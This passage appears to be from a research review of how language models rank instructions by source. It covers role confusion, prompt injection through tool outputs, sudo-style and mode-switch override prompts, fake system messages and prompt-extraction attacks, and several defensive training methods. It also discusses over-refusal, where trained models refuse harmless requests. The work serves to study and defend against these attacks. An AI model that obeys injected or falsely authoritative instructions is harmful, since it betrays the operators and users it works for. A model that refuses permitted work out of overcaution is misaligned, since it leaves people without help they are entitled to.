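Tool tags lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points, to between 76% and 88%. If the tags alone determined how the model classified the text, Userness would have been close to zero.

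### From misreading to obeying

To see whether such misreadings affect behaviour, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 tests on an agent based on gpt-oss-20b that had to summarise a web page. Each page contained the same unauthorised instruction, word for word, but the text around it varied. Some versions plainly stated who was speaking. Those that attributed the instruction to the user made up 24% of all versions but all of the top 5% by Userness. The agent obeyed the instruction 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

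Part of this rise could be because the stated source is itself persuasive. But Userness also predicted success when the researchers controlled for which role the text named. They estimated that the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high when Userness was ten percentage points higher. A separate set of attacks on trained refusals gives more direct evidence that style matters. Text that imitated a more trusted source succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% after the researchers rewrote the same argument in a neutral style.

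Newer commercial models also misjudge sources, though not because of style alone. Edelman and colleagues placed instructions in tool outputs and made them resemble user messages in both wording and format. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, followed these instructions at 63% to 104% of the rate at which they followed the same instructions from the real user. The test allowed any text in the tool's output, but some real tools would filter such text.

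In another experiment, the researchers asked models directly whether a passage came from a tool. Misleading wording hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation formatting did. GPT-5.4 was more often fooled by the wording. Each model seems to rely on a different mix of cues, and correcting its reliance on one may not correct its reliance on the others. When Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to ignore imitation formatting, it did not get better at ignoring misleading wording.

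### Distance from the start of the conversation

For system prompts, position seems to be a stronger cue than style. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to follow the system prompt and treat the user's text as material to work on. In one test, the model resisted every attack, but its success rate fell below 50% when the researchers added harmless general text before the operator's key instruction. Performance also declined when they changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. They concluded that the model had learned to give priority to whatever text came nearest the start.

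Ye and colleagues found a matching pattern inside gpt-oss-20b. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at the 100th token. On their probes, untagged text near the start scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell almost steadily with distance. The tagged system prompt scored only about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. When the system prompt was in its usual place at the start, the score still fell quickly as the text went on. The probes can't have introduced this pattern, because their training data contained no link between position and role.

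If other models work the same way, they will identify a rule at the end of a long system prompt less strongly as system text than a rule at the beginning. This could explain why system prompts lose priority as they get longer.

The researchers then tested whether the probes could predict when a user's instruction would override the system prompt. For 160 conflicts from Geng and colleagues' benchmark, they compared Systemness with Userness just before gpt-oss-20b replied. This comparison predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.74. Given one conflict that the user won and one that the user lost, it would rank them correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Token count had an AUC of 0.59 and average activation size 0.60. The probes therefore add information, but they leave much of the outcome unexplained.

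Tags still influence behaviour in at least some models. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models conflicting instructions and varied only how they delivered them. In the gpt-oss models, operators' text goes into a developer message, a role that Ye and colleagues' probes did not cover. When this message came last, the models followed it in about 88% of the conflicts where they followed one instruction or the other. When the same text was in a user message and labelled as operator policy, they followed it in 54% to 63%. The text came last in both cases, so the role itself made a large difference.

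The Qwen 3 models were much less likely to follow the operator. When an operator instruction at the start of the system message conflicted with a later message, they followed it only 6% to 17% of the time. In a related test, moving the instruction to the end increased how often they followed it by 20 to 48 percentage points. Placing text early may help a model recognise it as system text, but evidently does not ensure that the model obeys it.

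### What a claimed privilege might do

Ye and colleagues did not test chat users who claim a privileged mode, so any conclusion about sudo-style prompts is an inference. Their agent tests suggest that if a student poses as the operator and demands the answer, the model could process the demand partly as the operator's own instruction. Under OpenAI's ranking, this mistake would decide the outcome, because the later of two operator instructions prevails. It should matter much less for a request about weapons, which the model is supposed to refuse whoever asks. Role confusion of this kind would therefore weaken operator restrictions more than trained-in ones, which is the difference that users report. Trained refusals can still be overcome, as the 61% success rate against them shows.

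A student should find it harder to pass off a message as system text late in a conversation, because a message there scores low as system text whatever it claims. An opposite-mode prompt that claims no authority may not involve role confusion at all, since the model can correctly identify the student as its author and still treat it as a permitted request.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), by two researchers at the security company Operant AI, is the closest test of a sudo-style claim. Some of its attacks claimed superuser authority above the system prompt, but they appeared in documents the model was given to process, not in the user's request. The researchers adapted role probes to Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B and compared the attacks with 1,000 harmless documents. On Qwen, a successful attack scored higher than a harmless document for resemblance to system text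 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a failed attack. On Gemma, the figures were 80% and 76%.

The test's design may account for some of this gap, because Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with successful versions, most of which added wording that presented the instruction as authoritative. But the replacements made up only 53 of the 800 successes on Qwen, where the gap was wide, and 234 of the 569 on Gemma, where it was narrow.

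Claimed authority can also sway a model that isn't confused about who is writing. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar (2026) added notes to factual questions, attributing a wrong answer to a verified source. In seven of eight models, the notes overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers, and notes that sounded more authoritative had a stronger effect. In three families of open models, suppressing one direction in the activations largely removed this deference, while suppressing the direction linked to agreeing with users had much less effect. A sudo-style claim might trigger the same deference, but the experiment tested factual answers, not permissions.

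A request may not need to claim authority for a model to follow it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested agents that could delete files and read notes saved in their memory. All ten models carried out a casual deletion request that gave a reason but claimed no authority.

Models that make better use of an instruction's source may also withstand jailbreaks better. *How Language Models Choose Sides* tested user messages phrased as jailbreaks, and two Llama models followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time against them. gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B showed no comparable drop. Both give an instruction more weight when it comes from the system prompt than when it and the competing instruction are both in the user's message. The study covered only eight models, so other differences between them could explain this.

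### Misperceived source or disregarded rank

According to Ye and colleagues, models obey the wrong text because they misidentify its source. The rival explanation is that they identify the source correctly but do not act on its rank. Both lead to the same reply, so distinguishing them requires evidence from the model's internals or from its statements about the conversation.

Kariyappa and Suh reported that Gemma 4 31B could detect conflicts even when it no longer obeyed the system prompt. This is some evidence for the rival view, because detecting them requires some grasp of which instruction ranks higher.

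*How Language Models Choose Sides* looked for a similar signal in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. A linear probe predicted which side the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 80% when predicting from only the type of conflict and the phrasing of the instructions. Adding a direction derived from such probes to the activations raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four kinds of conflict. These results do not favour either explanation, because the activations would also predict the model's choice if it had misjudged the source of the text.

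Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, measured how strongly each instruction pushed the same Llama model towards the first token of its reply. The system and user instructions pushed in opposite directions in 26% of conflicts, which Zeng interprets as the model detecting the conflict. The system prompt had the stronger influence in only 11% of those cases. When the conflict was between a majority and a minority opinion, the majority had the stronger influence 72% of the time. These results fit the idea that the model detects the conflict but gives the system role little weight, though a single token is limited evidence.

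Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger support in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained probes to detect whether a tool's latest output contained an injected instruction. The probes worked well on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on attacks and tasks not in the training data. The models still sometimes followed the injected instructions. Gupta and Tembey cite a further result from this work on Qwen3-8B. In 47% of the 634 turns where the probe correctly flagged an injection, the model's reasoning explicitly identified the risk, but the model took no defensive action. However, a model can detect suspicious wording without identifying the text's source, and the study tested tool outputs, not system prompts.

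Leong first reported that models recognise forged claims of authority and obey them anyway, which supported the rival view, but withdrew that interpretation in October 2026. The keyword search behind it had mostly matched negated phrases. In a new run, the models expressed doubt in only 25 of the 509 cases in which they deleted the files. Leong could also identify the format of a source from the activations of four open models with at least 97.5% accuracy. But this was already possible at the first layer, so the signal may reflect little more than the formatting itself.

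On the other side, Edelman and colleagues asked two models who had sent each part of a tool's output. The models named the wrong sender for exactly the injected parts that had fooled them, which suggests that they had not registered the true source. But these attacks were designed to impersonate the user, so they are the cases where misperception was most likely.

Ye and colleagues' evidence also has limits. They probed four open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, but ran the 1,000 agent tests and the system-prompt experiments only on gpt-oss-20b. Linear probes also find only information that lies along a direction in the activations, so a model could record the true tag in another form that the probes miss. This might be how gpt-oss gives a late developer message so much weight. Most likely, both failures occur, in proportions that depend on the model and on whether the text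 imitates another source.

A model that misperceives the source of a text needs clearer marking of sources, while one that registers the source needs to learn to act on it. Dong and colleagues tried to get a model to do the latter without retraining. When their probe detected an injection, they started the model's reasoning with a short passage about the risk. On a difficult set of tasks, this reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to zero, without any change to how sources were marked.

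## Training models to rank instructions by source

A model that can tell who wrote an instruction still has to learn which instructions take priority. In instruction hierarchy training, developers give the model conversations in which instructions from different sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked source. The method comes from OpenAI. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbots to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with unrestricted access to the machine. Operating systems avoid this by giving programs different privileges, and the paper proposed doing the same for messages, with the system message ranked highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output and tool results. Operators wrote the system message at the time, before OpenAI gave them the separate developer role.

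### Examples of agreement and conflict

A model that ignored its users whenever it had a system prompt would be secure but useless. Wallace and colleagues therefore distinguish lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones ("aligned") from those that don't ("misaligned"). For example, if the system prompt sets up a chatbot to sell cars, a user's request to speak Spanish is aligned, and the chatbot should switch to Spanish and keep selling cars. If a user tells the chatbot that it is now a gardening helper, that instruction is misaligned, and the chatbot should ignore it if possible and otherwise refuse.

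The researchers produced aligned examples by a method they call context synthesis. A language model writes a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into those parts. The researchers then place the parts at different levels, perhaps asking for the poem in the system message and for Spanish in the user message, and train their model to reply as if the whole request had come from the highest level.

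For misaligned instructions, they used context ignorance, which teaches the model to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. One set of examples pairs system prompts that contain a rule, such as never giving legal advice, with user messages that try to trick the model into breaking it. When ignoring the user's instruction leaves nothing to answer, they trained the model to refuse. The paper's example is a user who tells the model it is now a bot that can do anything, so mode-switch prompts were among the targets from the start.

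For applications that only process text, such as translation, the researchers treated every instruction in the user's text as misaligned. To get correct replies, they added a warning to the system prompt not to follow instructions in the text, and discarded the cases where the model followed them anyway. They then trained the model on the remaining replies without the warning, so that it learned to ignore such instructions without being told to.

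### Early results

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had the same general training but no hierarchy examples. The model trained on the examples was more resistant to every type of attack they tried, including competing instructions from users and instructions hidden in web pages. The largest gain, 63%, was against attempts to make the model reveal its system prompt.

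The researchers deliberately left three types of attack out of training: jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password from the system prompt, and instructions hidden in the output of tools other than the browser. Resistance to these attacks rose by up to 34%, and by more than 30% for jailbreaks. They concluded that the model had internalised the hierarchy.

The jailbreak result supports that conclusion less strongly than it appears to. The training examples included refusals of the do-anything persona, which many jailbreaks use. The paper's appendix also describes the test jailbreaks as part of the system message. If that is accurate, the model cannot have resisted them by ranking the system message above the user's, and may instead have learned to refuse prompts with similar wording. Its over-refusals fit this explanation, since it did almost as well as the comparison model on most harmless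 requests but worse on harmless requests that the researchers put into templates from JailbreakChat.

Describing the ranking in the system message, without training the model to follow it, gave much less protection than the training did. But when the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried common prompt-injection techniques on GPT-4o mini, an early commercial model with hierarchy training, he found that the training made little difference. In *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, Willison quotes his conclusion that system instructions are "still not a security boundary".

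### The IH-Challenge algorithm

OpenAI's later approach relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) names three pitfalls of doing this naively. A model may break a higher-ranked rule because the rule is too complicated, and training then penalises it for a ranking mistake it did not make. Another language model used to judge the replies may misjudge conflicts that are subtle or a matter of opinion. The model being trained may also find a shortcut that earns rewards but is useless in practice, the most obvious being to refuse whatever looks suspicious.

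The training set designed around these pitfalls is *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). It defines the correct behaviour by narrowing down the set of acceptable replies one role at a time, in the order system, developer, user, tool. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies and *C*ᵢ the set of replies that would satisfy role *i*. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

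In the tutoring example, the operator's rule allows only replies that don't give away the answer. No such reply satisfies a student who demands the answer, so the demand has no effect. If the student asks for hints in Spanish, some replies satisfy both the rule and the request, and the model should choose one of those.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The researchers take a task that a language model has written in advance. It consists of a simple higher-ranked rule, such as answering only yes or no, a gap for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python script that checks whether a reply obeys the rule.
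2. An attacker model without safety guardrails writes a message for the gap, tries it on the current version of the model, sees whether the script passed the reply, and revises the message. It has a fixed number of tries.
3. The model answers the attacker's final message several times, and the script scores each reply.
4. An update to the weights makes passing replies more likely and failing ones less likely.

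The rules are simple enough that a model with the right priorities can always succeed. The script checks only whether the model followed the higher-ranked rule, so it works whatever the attacker writes. The attacker's weights never change, but its messages get harder to resist during training because it tests them on a model that keeps improving. To discourage the model from refusing by default, some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden. For example, the system message might give a password and state that it is not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal it. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Oracle*, had already built automatic checkers into synthetic training data for instruction hierarchies.

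### GPT-5 Mini before and after training

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way and tested it on conflicts unlike those in the training set. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Tutor that must not reveal an answer (developer against user) | 0.97 | 0.99 |
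| Graduate-level science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The first three rows come from conversations in which people had tried to break earlier OpenAI models. When users challenged an operator's instructions, the failure rate fell from 17% to 5%. The rate did not improve when an operator's instructions conflicted with OpenAI's, and the researchers don't explain why. The tutor in the fourth row, which has the answer in its prompt but may only give hints, rarely failed even before the training.

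The last two rows show that two scores fell after the training. The win rate comes from questions that resemble ordinary use of ChatGPT, and the preference score is meant to reflect which style of reply users like. OpenAI lists both declines under the heading "No capability regressions", which is true of the science questions but not of these two scores. An operator whose users never attack the chatbot would get slightly worse replies and protection it doesn't need.

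In one test, which Guo and colleagues call impersonation, the attacker inserts a fake system message that gives the attacker authority, much like a sudo-style prompt. The trained model resisted this significantly better than the original. The researchers count impersonation as held out of training, but the attacker model was free to explore different strategies and could have found this one on its own.

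People who could refine their attacks succeeded more often than one would expect from fixed tests. The researchers paid 127 testers to break the rules, typically offering a shared bounty of $510 for each combination of model and task type. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they averaged more attempts per task on the trained version (52, compared with 33). An attacker model also became steadily more successful when the researchers trained it against a fixed copy of the improved GPT-5 Mini.

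Guo and colleagues suggest training attacker and defender together as a next step. OpenAI has since trained its models against the automated attacker GPT-Red.

### Safety rules in the system prompt

Guo and colleagues also measured safety steerability, which is how much safer a model becomes when safety rules are added to its system prompt. They took difficult conversations on subjects such as harassment and personal data, and added rules on the relevant subject to the system prompt. With these rules, the original GPT-5 Mini behaved unsafely 6.6% of the time and the trained version 0.7%. The trained version was about as helpful as the original, so it was not simply refusing more.

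They argue that the written rules turn an unsafe request into a conflict between the system message and the user. A model that has learned to resolve such conflicts can handle unsafe requests the same way. Most of the rules it trained on were far more trivial, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret.

This result suggests that a restriction written as text can prevent nearly all the behaviour it forbids if the model is trained strongly enough to obey the system prompt. But GPT-5 Mini already had trained refusals on these subjects, so the 0.7% reflects both those refusals and the written rule.

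### Training models to reason about the conflict

The model can also reason about the same rule before it replies. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, built a training set called VerIH with 7,192 examples of rules that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase. In half of them, a language model had rewritten the user's message to conflict with the system prompt. The researchers told the model to think about how the two messages relate and trained it by reinforcement learning.

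They compared the trained models with untrained ones on IHEval, the benchmark of formatting disputes, competing tasks and gatekeeper attacks. The table gives scores out of 100 for cases where instructions conflict.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning, told to consider the ranking | After VerIH training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16.5 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1 | 34.8 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
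| Qwen3-14B | 29.1 | 40.7 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9 | 71.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |

Training added 17 points for Qwen3-8B but only 1.5 for the newest and largest model, which needed little more than an instruction to consider the ranking. Training gave the other models an ability they mostly lacked. After training, Qwen3-8B explicitly discussed the relation between the two messages in 92% of its traces on conflicts, up from 68%. Its score on multi-turn conversations also rose from 40.6 to 84.5, although it had trained only on single messages.

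As in OpenAI's experiment, the effect carried over to safety, even though the training examples contained no safety material. Zheng and colleagues put general safety rules in the system prompt and tried disguised harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, complied with 64.1% of them before training and still complied with 41.3% afterwards. It answered 97.6% of harmless requests after training, compared with 99.2% before.

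VerIH and IH-Challenge base the reward on the model's final reply. Unlike a reward for good reasoning alone, this also penalises the realisation failures that Kariyappa and Suh found, in which a model reasons correctly but then breaks the rule.

### Resolving conflicts with logic

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, first leave the decision to a separate program. The program splits the conversation into single instructions, and a language model checks every pair for contradictions. A logic solver then selects the best set of instructions that do not contradict one another. Each instruction has the weight

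*w* = *B*^(*K* − *A*)

where *A* is 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the user and 2 for tools and other material, *K* is a constant and *B* is a very large number. The solver maximises the total weight of the instructions it keeps. Because *B* is so large, one system instruction outweighs all the user's instructions together, but a user's instruction that contradicts nothing stays in the set. The chatbot then receives the selected instructions along with notices about the ones the solver rejected.

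Running the solver for every message is slow, so the researchers also used its decisions to create 43,380 training examples, each with one reply that follows the ranking and one that violates it. They trained models in three ways. Imitation training teaches the model to reproduce the replies that follow the ranking. Preference training makes those replies more likely relative to the ones that violate it. The third method uses a loss function the researchers designed, which adds a term meant to concentrate probability on the reply that follows the ranking.

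The results for Qwen3-4B, again on IHEval, differ sharply between formatting rules and the gatekeeper task.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Formatting, no conflict | Formatting, conflict | Gatekeeper, no conflict | Gatekeeper, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4 | 33.5 | 97.2 | 13.1 |
| With the solver | 88.5 | 33.8 | 97.2 | 13.8 |
| Imitation training | 82.5 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 45.0 |
| Preference training | 88.3 | 47.6 | 96.0 | 9.8 |
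| The researchers' own loss | 87.8 | 35.5 | 97.5 | 12.5 |

The solver itself made almost no difference here. It did raise one score from 1.0 to 77.0 when the conflicting instruction was in a tool's output, but simply prompting the model to reason did slightly better, at 80.0. Preference training improved compliance with formatting rules but made the gatekeeper easier to fool. Imitation training made the gatekeeper much harder to fool, but also much worse at the same job when nobody was attacking it.

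The other model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B, reacted differently. Preference training raised its gatekeeper score under attack from 19.3 to 30.6, whereas imitation training ruined its ordinary performance. Yang and colleagues built their examples mainly from everyday disagreements, not deliberate attacks. Learning to settle everyday conflicts evidently doesn't always help a model resist attacks, which may be why OpenAI includes an attacker in its training.

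Mode-switch prompts are also difficult for a system that looks for contradictions. When a student declares that the tutor is now in examiner mode, the conflict with the rule about hints is only implied by what an examiner would do, so a check of sentence pairs could easily miss it.

### Over-refusal

The simplest way for a model to resist every override is to refuse anything that resembles one, and training can easily push it towards this. When Guo and colleagues removed the training tasks that penalise needless refusals, GPT-5 Mini's average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, so a developer who looked only at attack success rates would have chosen this version. But its score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and its helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

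One VerIH result is similarly misleading. When Zheng and colleagues turned off reasoning during training, Qwen3-8B became more reluctant in general without getting better at ranking instructions. It complied with fewer disguised harmful requests (27.6% instead of 41.3%), but it also answered only 77.6% of harmless requests, and its score on conflicts fell to 45.3.

Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tried to reduce the problem by treating some violations as worse than others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on five levels, from the provider's policies (0) and the operator's system prompt (1) to the user's message (3) and data from tools (4). Ordinary preference training treats all violations alike. Theirs requires the good reply to beat the bad one by a margin that depends on the levels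 involved:

δ = α(*j* − *i*)(4 − *i*)

Here *i* is the level of the instruction that should prevail, *j* is the level of the instruction that would override it, and α is a constant. If a user tries to override the operator, the margin is 2 × 3 × α = 6α. If an instruction in a tool's output would override the user's, the margin is only α.

With these margins, the model followed the higher-ranked instruction in 83.8% of conflicts and refused 5.7% of matching harmless prompts. With ordinary preference training, the rates were 81.4% and 12.0%. The study has only one training run for each version, so the small difference on conflicts could be due to chance.

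Marking the source of the text had a much larger effect. In these models, each token carries a learned signal for its level, in addition to the tags around the message. When the researchers removed this signal from a version with simpler margins, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.4% to 57.6%. They suggest that the model could no longer connect a passage with its level, so it refused almost anything structured like a layered prompt. This is also role confusion, but it makes the model overcautious instead of leading it to obey the wrong source.

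### Forbidden and permitted changes of mode

Most instruction conflicts in training data are about how to perform a task, such as whether a reply may contain a certain word, but a mode-switch prompt often tries to replace the task. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, distinguish goals, which specify what to accomplish, from constraints, which limit how to do it. They report that neither IH-Challenge nor a comparable training set from NVIDIA contains conflicts between two goals.

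To fill this gap, they wrote 9,544 examples in which the system prompt and the user's message each contain an instruction to process the other. The system prompt might tell the model to put the user's message between tags, while the user asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. A program computes the result of each instruction, so it is clear which one the model followed.

The researchers then tested the trained models on more realistic conflicts in four benchmarks. They divided each model's score under conflict by its score without conflict, to separate its priorities from its general ability. Preference training on the artificial examples raised this percentage by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. Adding the examples to part of NVIDIA's set raised it by 18.0 and 10.5 points compared with training on that part alone. Average performance on tasks without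 conflicts changed by less than two points.

This suggests that training on whole-task conflicts could help against mode-switch prompts, but Chen and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the trained models. Their examples always reward the model for treating the user's message as material to process rather than following it. In some tests the trained models did better with a conflict than without one, which the researchers see as a sign of over-defence.

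Some changes of mode are legitimate. A general-purpose chatbot should agree to act as a blunt examiner, but the tutor should not. Training a model only to reject requests containing words such as "mode" or "developer" would block permitted changes too. Training needs examples in which the right reply to similar user messages depends on the system prompt, as in the IH-Challenge tasks where a password may or may not be confidential.

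The definition of a conflict also matters. Wallace and colleagues counted requests unrelated to the system prompt as misaligned, so their car-selling chatbot should not explain an equation from fluid dynamics. Under the rule in IH-Challenge, it may do so unless the operator has restricted it to cars. This gives users more freedom, but an operator who wants the chatbot to stay on one subject has to say so explicitly.

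Operators may also want a real privileged mode. TensorTrust, a game in which the system prompt sets the conditions for granting access, is a rough test of this. After VerIH training, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 32.6% of the time, down from 49.1%, while the model's score on cases where it should cooperate stayed at 86.8%. At least in this small model, stronger resistance to false claims did not lead to more rejections of legitimate ones.

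In the toy model, hierarchy training raises *b*, the strength of the tutor's rule about hints, but it protects only the instructions the operator wrote. If the operator tells the tutor to be encouraging but forgets to mention answers in the system prompt, a student who asks for the solution breaks no rule, and a model that ranks instructions perfectly by source will provide it.

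## Strengthening the system prompt by other means

Hierarchy training teaches a model to rank instructions. Researchers have also changed how a message's source is encoded in the model's input, how the model chooses its next token and how operators word their rules. Operators can enforce some rules with ordinary software instead of relying on the model.

### A source signal on every token

A rule in the middle of a long system prompt may be hundreds of tokens from the nearest role tag. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead labels every token with its source.

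A model begins by replacing each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. The same word gets the same numbers whoever wrote it. The researchers added a very small second table with one entry for each of four sources: system, user, outside data and the model's own output. The application knows where each token came from, so the software can look up both entries and add them:

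input for a token = *E*_token[word] + *E*_segment[source]

In Llama-3-8B, the second table holds only 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 numbers, which the researchers trained along with the other weights. A user can imitate the style of a system prompt, but every token they write still carries the table's entry for user text.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with and without the second table on three sets of examples. They then tried to make it print the word "hacked", reveal its system prompt, or answer harmful requests placed in templates from JailbreakChat. The results table shows how often the model resisted, first without the source signal and then with it.

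| Training examples | Injected commands | Attempts to extract the system prompt | JailbreakChat templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 47.3% → 69.9% | 70.5% → 97.5% | 25.8% → 33.1% |
| Chat with detailed system prompts | 46.7% → 61.2% | 69.5% → 90.3% | 35.9% → 36.9% |
| Hierarchy examples with attacks | 65.5% → 73.2% | 80.8% → 91.9% | 35.5% → 41.0% |

The 97.5% overstates that model's resistance, because the model followed instructions so poorly that it sometimes leaked only part of the prompt, which counted as resistance. The last column is closest to mode-switch prompts and shows the smallest gains, though it measures refusals of harmful requests, not obedience to an operator. No version gave a safe reply more than 4% of the time against jailbreaks that attackers had optimised.

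Other researchers have found smaller benefits. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, added segment embeddings to four small models and saw no clear improvement against users who tried to override the system prompt. They also point out that segment embeddings rule out some of the efficient software for running models. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, found that segment embeddings reduced injection attacks by at most one or two percentage points on average, compared with ordinary markers.

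Their own method, ASIDE, rotates the embedding of every data token by turning each pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). On one set of attacks, this cut the average success rate from 45.6% to 28.1%. However, ASIDE separates instructions from data, and a chat user's message is usually both. It would suit the tutor less well than a translation service, where the user's text is only material to work on.

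*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for modest results. It argues that a source label can guarantee separation only if users cannot write the label and every layer of the model preserves it. Users cannot write segment embeddings, but these enter at the first layer and later layers can blur them.

### Training on operators' real prompts

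Many experiments use system prompts with a single artificial rule. Mu and colleagues instead collected real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat, where people publish custom chatbots, and found an average of 5.1 guardrails per prompt. They define a guardrail as an instruction that a judge can objectively mark as kept or broken, which includes replying only in English but excludes being humorous.

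Their benchmark, RealGuardrails, includes 239 handwritten tests based on 14 of these prompts. Some user messages fit the system prompt and some conflict with it, but none uses a jailbreak technique. GPT-4o passed 65% of the tests, the reasoning model o3-mini 83% and DeepSeek R1 47%. In a separate stress test, the researchers gave models between one and twenty if-then rules for an adventure game. Performance fell towards zero as the number of rules grew, even though nobody asked the models to break any. A chatbot with a long system prompt may therefore break a rule even when the user hasn't tried to make it do so.

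The researchers used another 1,850 prompts for training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about five messages that fitted each prompt and five that conflicted with it, and GPT-4o supplied the replies. The researchers fine-tuned small models on these replies, then used preference training to favour GPT-4o's replies over worse ones from a weaker model. Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate on the handwritten tests rose from 52% to 67%. The trained model also beat GPT-4o mini, which had OpenAI's hierarchy training, on all five of the study's main benchmarks.

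Realistic prompts may not account for all of the improvement, because RealGuardrails supplied only about an eighth of the examples in the first training stage and a third in the second. The first stage also mattered for security. When Llama skipped it and received only preference training, it passed 72% of the handwritten tests, but its score on the access game TensorTrust fell from 55% to 47%.

### Amplifying the system prompt

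Classifier-free guidance needs no training. It comes from image generation, where it keeps pictures close to their description. At each step, the software computes the model's prediction twice, once with the system prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

log *p̂*(*w*) = log *p*(*w* | without) + *γ* [log *p*(*w* | with) − log *p*(*w* | without)]

Here *w* is a possible next token, and the software rescales the results so the probabilities add up to 1. When *γ* is 1, the formula gives the model's normal prediction. A higher *γ* pushes the reply further from what the model would write without the system prompt.

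Suppose a student demands an answer, and the tutor's next token can begin either a hint or the answer. Without the system prompt, the chance of a hint is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. With it, the chance is 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, so the system prompt multiplies the odds by six. Setting *γ* to 2 applies that factor twice, which raises the odds to 4 to 1 and the chance of a hint to 80%.

In the toy model, *γ* multiplies *b*, the strength of the operator's rule. If a mode-switch prompt has already reduced *b* to zero, the two predictions are identical and *γ* has no effect.

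Mu and colleagues excluded any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, to guard against nonsense. They then tested guidance on the original Llama 3.1 8B and on their fine-tuned version.

| Test | Original | Original with guidance | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten conflicts and ordinary requests | 51.9% | 57.7% | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| Distraction by examples of other tasks | 63.3% | 78.8% | 81.3% | 83.9% |
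| Simple rules under pressure | 62.3% | 64.0% | 85.3% | 86.6% |
| TensorTrust | 55.4% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| Format instructions, no conflict | 66.6% | 77.2% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

Guidance helped the original model most when it had lost track of its instructions, and least when users pressed it to break a rule. It added little after fine-tuning. The table slightly overstates the gains, because the researchers tried ten values of *γ* above 1 and it shows the best result for each test.

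Running the model twice per token also takes more compute, and an operator who rents a commercial model usually cannot access the probabilities. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that guidance is not widely used for language models.

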